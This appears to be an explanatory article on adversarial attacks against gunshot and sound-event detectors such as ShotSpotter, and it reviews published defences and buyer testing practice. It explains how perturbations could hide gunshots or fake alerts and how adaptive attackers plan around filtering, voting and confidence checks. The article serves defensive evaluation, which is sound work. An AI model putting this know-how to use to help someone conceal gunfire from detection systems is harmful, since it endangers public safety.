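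Roanoke, Virginia, approved 75 Raven gunshot detectors in April and ended the programme within months. Crews had installed 41, 30 of them in the wrong places, partly because someone had typed "Grange Ave." instead of "Orange Ave." Tuccille, who opposes the technology, lists Chicago, San Diego and San Antonio among the cities that have also dropped gunshot detection, and says the usual reasons are cost, effectiveness and privacy.

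### Would anyone notice an attack?

The New York audit describes no adversarial attack on ShotSpotter, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, there or elsewhere. The auditors were checking a contract and had no category for deliberate interference. If an attack had hidden a gunshot from the system, they would have counted an ordinary false negative if someone reported the shooting, and nothing if nobody did. They would have counted a deliberate false alarm among the 771 unconfirmed alerts or the 47 unfounded ones.

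Investigators would have to go back to the recordings to find an attack. ShotSpotter's sensors in New York keep 24 hours of audio, which company staff can search if they receive evidence of a missed shot. If they found a clear bang that the software had not classified as gunfire, they could test whether it misclassified the same recording again and whether removing faint added sounds corrected the label. The NYPD policy mentions the search for the missing gunshot but not these tests.

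The company also computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the audio and data from its sensors so that it can show nobody has altered them. The hash would reveal later edits to a recording, but not a perturbation played through the air, because the sensor would record that as part of the original sound.

Any investigation would have to start quickly. If nobody reports the missed shot within a day, the sensor deletes the recording.

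## Tests of the proposed defences

An operator may never learn that someone hid a gunshot from the system, so a defence has to work at the moment of the shot. Researchers have retrained classifiers on altered sounds, cleaned the audio before classifying it, and built classifiers meant to be harder to attack. Most of these defences helped somewhat in their designers' own tests. Several designers didn't try the harder test of an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and plans around it.

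### Retraining on noisy sounds

White noise at a level of 0.05 made one classifier miss about four-fifths of the gunshots in its test. To defend against this, dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021) added noisy recordings to the classifier's training set (*Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*). Accuracy at that noise level rose from 0.59 to 0.997, or one error in 300 recordings, and was at least 0.98 at all eleven noise levels they tried.

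The researchers also retrained the classifier with traffic and speech as the noise. Accuracy rose from 0.92 to 1.00 for gunshots and from 0.71 to 1.00 for breaking glass. These perfect scores are suspicious because the researchers added noise to every threatening sound in the training set and to none of the harmless ones, then tested the classifier in the same way. It could have learned to treat traffic noise as a sign of a gunshot, in which case it might raise the alarm whenever a car passed.

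The same problem may affect the white-noise result. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh give the number of noisy training recordings per level as 100 in one place and 200 in another. With ten levels, the noisy recordings make up either half the training set, presumably the gunshots, or all of it. Accuracy also rose slightly as the noise got louder, from 0.98 at the faintest level to 0.997 at 0.05 and above. At the loudest level, the noise typically had half the gunshot's peak amplitude, so over a clip of several seconds it probably had far more energy than the shot. If only the gunshots were noisy, a network could do well at that level by recognising the noise.

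The retrained classifier can't have relied on noise alone, because its accuracy was still 0.98 when the noise was faintest, at 80 decibels below the peak. This is the closest result to a test on clean sounds, on which the original classifier scored 0.99, so retraining probably reduced accuracy on them only slightly.

The tests of the retrained classifier used only the kinds of noise it had trained on. An attacker who knew this could switch to another kind of noise or compute a perturbation. Adding the same noise to harmless sounds would have been an easy way to check what the classifier had learned.

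### Cleaning the sound first

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh also tried to remove the noise with spectral gating, which estimates how loud the noise is in each frequency band and turns down any sound below that level. The method normally needs a sample of the noise by itself. A defender doesn't have one, so the researchers used the whole recording, including the gunshot. A loud shot raises the noise estimate, so the gate may remove part of the shot's fading tail.

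Denoising raised the gunshot classifier's accuracy only from 0.59 to 0.62 at a noise level of 0.05. If all the errors were missed gunshots, denoising cut the number missed from about 123 to 114 out of 150. At the faintest noise level, denoising left accuracy at 0.98, so it seems to do little harm to clean recordings.

The results for breaking glass are hard to believe. Denoising cut accuracy from 0.93 to 0.57 at a noise level of 0.05, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.96 at twice that level. The researchers describe the gain for glass under white noise as about 1% at most, which doesn't match their table. They also claim that retraining and denoising work together, but report no test of the combination and list one as future work.

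Su and colleagues tested simpler processing as a defence against their attack on sound event detectors. Downsampling reduces the number of samples per second, then fills the gaps with straight lines. Going from 44,100 samples per second to 16,000, for example, removes everything above 8,000 hertz. Smoothing replaces each sample with the mean or median of three neighbours. Adding random noise did little to stop the attack.

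| Processing | Recurrent: target cells changed | Recurrent: SNR | Transformer: target cells changed | Transformer: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.81% | 20.16 dB | 91.77% | 13.55 dB |
| Downsampling | 72.01% | 20.42 dB | 50.85% | 7.04 dB |
| Mean smoothing | 70.57% | 22.29 dB | 62.85% | 10.08 dB |
| Median smoothing | 76.48% | 19.19 dB | 56.76% | 9.79 dB |
| Random noise | 80.26% | 15.01 dB | 80.87% | 12.08 dB |

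Downsampling cut the attack's success rate by 41 percentage points on the transformer but by only 10 on the recurrent network. The processing was much harsher in the transformer test, which may explain the gap. Downsampling hardly changed the SNR for the recurrent network, but it lowered the SNR for the transformer to 7 decibels. At that level, the difference between the processed recording and the original had more than four times the energy that the attack had added. The table therefore doesn't show that downsampling protects transformers better.

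The sampling rate could cause a difference like this. Averaging three neighbouring samples lowers a 4,000-hertz tone by about 1 decibel at 44,100 samples per second, but by 9.5 decibels at 16,000.

Harsh processing could also make a detector miss real events. Su and colleagues don't report how well the detectors worked on processed audio that had not been attacked. Their success rates combine inserted events with deleted ones. Processing that made a detector less sensitive would therefore remove many fake events and look like a good defence, while making real threats easier to hide. Downsampling would remove more of the sound of breaking glass than of a gunshot.

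The paper does not describe an attack recalculated with the defence in place. Downsampling and mean smoothing are simple arithmetic, so an attacker can include them when calculating the gradient, much as speech researchers include simulated echo. The 50.85% figure therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the downsampling.

Recent work on speech also casts doubt on these defences. *IO-RAE* (2026) describes recordings altered to keep machines from transcribing private speech. Smoothing, filtering and compression interfered to varying degrees with attempts to produce a chosen transcription, but the recogniser still transcribed the recordings incorrectly nearly 100% of the time. Someone hiding a gunshot similarly doesn't need a specific output, because any benign label will do. However, the method relies on relatively strong changes to the audio, so the result provides little evidence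 about very faint ones.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists more elaborate defences for speech. One uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step, to restore the original sound. Another transcribes parts of a recording separately and checks that the results match the transcription of the whole. The second defence suits speech better than gunshots, because a gunshot may last only a third of a second, leaving few parts to compare.

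### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training replaces ordinary noise with perturbations computed against the network itself. For a sound x and its attacked version x′, the network learns to lower

w · L(x) + (1 − w) · L(x′),

where L is the loss for the correct label and w sets how much the clean sound counts. Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, tested this on six networks, four kinds of spectrogram and two collections of everyday sounds, including UrbanSound8K. They used FGSM to make the training examples because stronger attacks would have taken too long.

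The defence reduced accuracy by an average of about 17 percentage points on one collection and 20 on UrbanSound8K. The accuracy of ResNet-56, the most accurate network, fell from 91% to about 65% on city sounds.

In return, the networks became harder to fool. Before retraining, the researchers had allowed six attacks to make changes large enough to fool each network more than 90% of the time. When they ran new attacks on the retrained networks and limited the changes to the same total size, the fooling rate dropped to between 49% and 59%. Without the limit, the rate rose above 90% again, but the changes had to be about twice as large on average (1.4 to 2.9 times). In the linear example, doubling the change would raise ε from 0.18 to 0.36, which is still far less than the normal variation in a spectrogram.

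Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient, so rerunning gradient attacks on the retrained networks is a reasonable adaptive test. The published success rates are averages over all six attacks, but a real attacker would pick the best one. If the average is 55%, one attack could have succeeded every time while the other five averaged 46%.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. For ResNet-56 on city sounds, retraining cuts accuracy from 91% to 65% without attacks and raises it from roughly 10% to 45% under attack. If every error matters equally, retraining reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 43% of the sounds. This threshold is approximate because the fooling rates are areas under a curve of attack success. It also ignores that an attacker would choose the sounds that matter most. Even so, a city detector picks up thousands of harmless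 bangs and may never receive an adversarial one.

Newer results suggest that adversarial training need not reduce performance on clean recordings so much. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training improved this performance by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training. They measured it by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the recordings that contain a species above the others. Adversarial training also improved robustness. Under one white-box attack, a score for how much performance a model retained rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

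The bird-sound study used a more advanced method than the 2020 study, penalising the network when its output for an attacked sound differed from its output for the clean one. It also made small worst-case changes to the network's weights during training. The choice of test recordings may matter as much as the method. The networks learned from recordings made with microphones aimed at individual birds, and were tested on recordings from unattended microphones, which pick up everything around them. Training on perturbed sounds may have taught the networks to ignore details that differed between the two kinds of recording.

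A gunshot detector trained on studio recordings faces a similar mismatch when it is used on a street, so adversarial training might help it even when nobody attacks. No result here confirms this for gunshots, and the 2020 study pooled them with nine other classes of city sound.

### A classifier without a deep network

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the neural classifier with a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes. Their system turns the sound into wavelet spectrograms, sharpens and compresses them, and smooths them with a small network trained to remove noise. It then describes patches of each spectrogram by their local shapes and sorts these descriptions into groups. The SVM receives only the resulting summary.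 The researchers hoped this processing would remove small perturbations.

The new system was 86.4% accurate on city sounds, compared with 91.1% for the best deep network. The gap was 11 percentage points on a collection with 50 classes. Attacks designed for deep networks fooled the two networks in the study about 95% of the time and the new system 51%.

That comparison favours the system because the researchers computed the attacks on the deep networks and then tried them on the SVM, so it measures only how well the attacks transfer. Attacks made for deep networks fooled a plain SVM in the same study 67% of the time, while attacks designed for SVMs fooled it 94% of the time. The SVM attacks fooled the new system 62% of the time, compared with 53% to 55% for the deep networks. One of the two SVM attacks also corrupts the labels in the training data, which someone outside the company could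 hardly do.

The figures may understate the system's robustness. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe the fooling rate as the share of attacked sounds that a model misclassified, which could include sounds it would have misclassified anyway. On the 50-class collection, the system mislabelled about 40% of clean sounds and had a fooling rate of 46% to 53% under the deep-network attacks, so those attacks may have had very little effect.

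The researchers didn't report an attack built for the whole chain. Picking out local shapes and sorting them into groups give no useful gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack could fail even if adversarial examples were plentiful. An adaptive attacker can replace such a step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke several image defences that way. Until someone tries the same here, the 62% figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

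### Checking the model's confidence

An operator could ignore or review labels that the classifier gives with unusually low confidence. Ntalampiras suggested this after comparing his network's confidence before and after an attack. When he made background noise classify as a threat, the network was less confident in the false label than it had been in the true one. When he tried to make gunshots and car crashes classify as benign, its confidence stayed about the same. A confidence check might therefore catch false alarms but would miss hidden threats, which are more dangerous. He concluded that attacks that hide threats need a different defence, but he didn't build or test either defence.

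The difference may come from the choice of attacks. The false-alarm example used the saliency map attack, which leaves the sound just past the classifier's decision boundary, while the hiding example used FGSM, which can push it well past. Using the same attack for both examples would have been a fairer comparison.

It is also unclear whether the hiding result describes successful attacks. Ntalampiras writes that the confidence shown is for the original class, gunshot or car crash. A sound now classified as background can't also be classified as a gunshot with over 99% confidence, so the figure may mostly describe attacks that failed. He used ε = 0.3 for this comparison, and even at ε = 1 the attack hid only about 15% of threats.

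An attacker who knows about the check can still get a confident label by raising the margin κ in the Carlini and Wagner attack, but this requires a larger change to the sound. The check would therefore probably stop false-alarm attacks that don't account for it, while attackers who plan for it would have to make a somewhat louder change.

Using confidence to find hidden gunshots would also create a lot of work for the operator, who would have to review doubtful "background" labels when nearly everything a microphone picks up is background. If a sensor classified one clip per second and flagged 1% of them, someone would have to check 864 clips a day. A trigger that passes on only sudden sounds would reduce that number.

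### Letting several sensors vote

A network of sensors could require several of them to recognise a gunshot before it raises an alert. Suppose that four sensors hear a shot, each classifies it separately, and an attack fools each one with probability p, independently of the others. If three must agree, the attacker hides the shot by fooling any two:

probability hidden = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

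The table uses 15%, the best hiding rate in Ntalampiras's experiment, and 80%, close to Su and colleagues' result for the recurrent network. Neither figure was measured on separate outdoor sensors, and the 80% is a share of cells, not events. The last column assumes that each sensor misclassifies an ordinary bang as a gunshot 5% of the time.

| Rule for an alert | Shot hidden if p = 15% | Shot hidden if p = 80% | False alarm from a harmless bang |
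|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor on its own | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Three of four agree | 11% | 97% | 0.05% |
| Two of four agree | 1.2% | 82% | 1.4% |
| Any one of four | 0.05% | 41% | 19% |

Requiring votes from three of the four sensors almost eliminates ordinary false alarms, but it does little against a weak hiding attack and makes a strong one more effective. Once p, the chance that the attack fools any one sensor, exceeds about 23%, the attack succeeds more often against three-of-four voting than against a single sensor. Raising an alarm on any one vote protects best against hiding, but about one in five harmless bangs then sets off an alarm.

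The figures for hidden shots depend heavily on the sensors failing independently, which is doubtful. Sensors from one manufacturer probably run the same model, so a perturbation that fools one has a good chance of fooling the others. All four also record the same shot, and if it is faint or unusual, all four may classify it with low confidence. If the sensors always succeeded or failed together, every voting rule would give the same 15% or 80% as a single sensor. If they did so only half the time and were independent otherwise, the chance of hiding a shot under the any-one rule would be 7.5% at p = 15%, about 150 times the figure in the table.

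Distance and echo have the opposite effect, since the same added sound reaches each sensor differently. That probably lowers p for each sensor, but it doesn't make the sensors independent. Running different models on different sensors should help more. The transfer experiments partly support this, though examples made for one model still fooled others fairly often, and an attacker with access to all the models could compute one perturbation to target them all.

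ShotSpotter's rule that at least three sensors must pick up a sound applies before classification, so it isn't this kind of vote. Fooling the classifier could still hide the shot, unless any human review that follows catches it.

### A guarantee against very faint changes

All the defences so far leave open whether a better attack would defeat them. Randomised smoothing avoids this by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the label. The system classifies many copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and takes the most common label. If that label wins with probability at least p, it can't change as long as the total size of the perturbation is below

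R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns the probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee also covers adaptive attacks, except for a small chance that the random copies gave a misleading estimate of p.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to five-second recordings of everyday sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies of each to calculate the guarantee. The system gave the right label with some guarantee for 65.5% of recordings at the strongest noise level they used and 68.7% at the weakest.

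The guarantee covered only tiny changes to the sound. With the strongest noise, a change had to be 73 decibels fainter than the sound in the median case, and with the weakest noise, 91 decibels fainter. Su and colleagues' perturbations were only 14 to 20 decibels fainter than the sound, so their amplitude was over 400 times too large for the guarantee to cover. Even the 2019 attacks on sound classifiers, which were around 50 decibels fainter than the sound, fall well outside the guarantee.

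If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is, with high confidence, at least 99.93%, which corresponds to 3.2 standard deviations. At σ = 0.02, the guarantee is then 3.2 × 0.02 = 0.064, which matches the median that Park and colleagues report. Ten times as many copies would extend the guarantee by only about a fifth.

The main obstacle is the number of audio samples. Random noise is spread over all 80,000 samples in the recording, so its total size is 0.02 × √80,000 = 5.7, almost 90 times the largest change the guarantee covers. To cover a perturbation 20 decibels quieter than the sound with the same formula, the system would have to recognise sounds under noise about 19 decibels louder than the sounds themselves, which no classifier is likely to do.

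Park and colleagues mainly argue that the size of a guarantee means little by itself. Smoothing the log-Mel spectrogram instead of the waveform raised the share of everyday sounds with a guarantee from 65.5% to 68.4%, but the guarantee then covered changes to the spectrogram and did not directly cover changes to the sound. Clipping the noisy waveform to a fixed range altered it more than 200 times as much as the noise had. The guarantee remained valid, but it applied to a classifier that includes the clipping.

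### What a buyer should test

A city or a shop owner needs test results to judge a detector, because a claim that it is "robust to noise" is not enough. The supplier should first test the detector without an attack, using live shots or real breaking glass at realistic distances, and report missed events and false alarms separately. It should then repeat the same test with every defence switched on. The 2020 adversarial training results show how much a defence can reduce accuracy on unattacked sounds, and a supplier that reports results only for attacked sounds would hide that loss.

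Noise tests should cover harmless sounds as well as threatening ones. They should include kinds of noise absent from training, and noise with no event in it. Otherwise a classifier that has learned to treat noise as a gunshot could pass with a perfect score. The supplier should give the signal-to-noise ratio of each recording, measured during the event.

The buyer should ask for separate results for adversarial attacks that hide threats and those that fake them, broken down by class, at the alert threshold the product will use. The results should be measured in missed alerts rather than changed frames.

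Independent testers need access to the model's parameters, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. They should attack the complete product and account for its filters, downsampling and voting when computing the attack. If part of the defence is random, the attack should average over many random runs. If a step gives no gradient, the testers should replace it with a smooth approximation and also try attacks that need no gradient. They should raise the limit on how much the attack can change the sound until the attack succeeds every time.

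The test report should follow the rules Park and colleagues propose for guarantees, which are just as useful for attacks. It should state whether the attack changed the waveform or the spectrogram, how the software adjusted the volume, how large the change was relative to the sound, and what processing followed. Two suppliers' results are comparable only if these details match.

For a network of sensors, the testers should record how often an attack fools several sensors on the same shot. Multiplying the single-sensor rates assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is what the buyer needs to check. Playback tests at a closed site would show how much of a digital attack's effect remains after the sound travels through air, without exposing a working system.

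The sample also has to be large enough. If the detector catches all 59 attacked gunshots, the buyer can be 95% confident that the attack hides fewer than 5% of such shots. Getting below 1% takes 299 shots without a miss. Both numbers assume independent trials, so repeated attacks on the same six recordings wouldn't count towards them.

A supplier that retrains its model should compute the attacks again for the new version, because a perturbation computed for the old model may stop working even if the new model is just as easy to fool.
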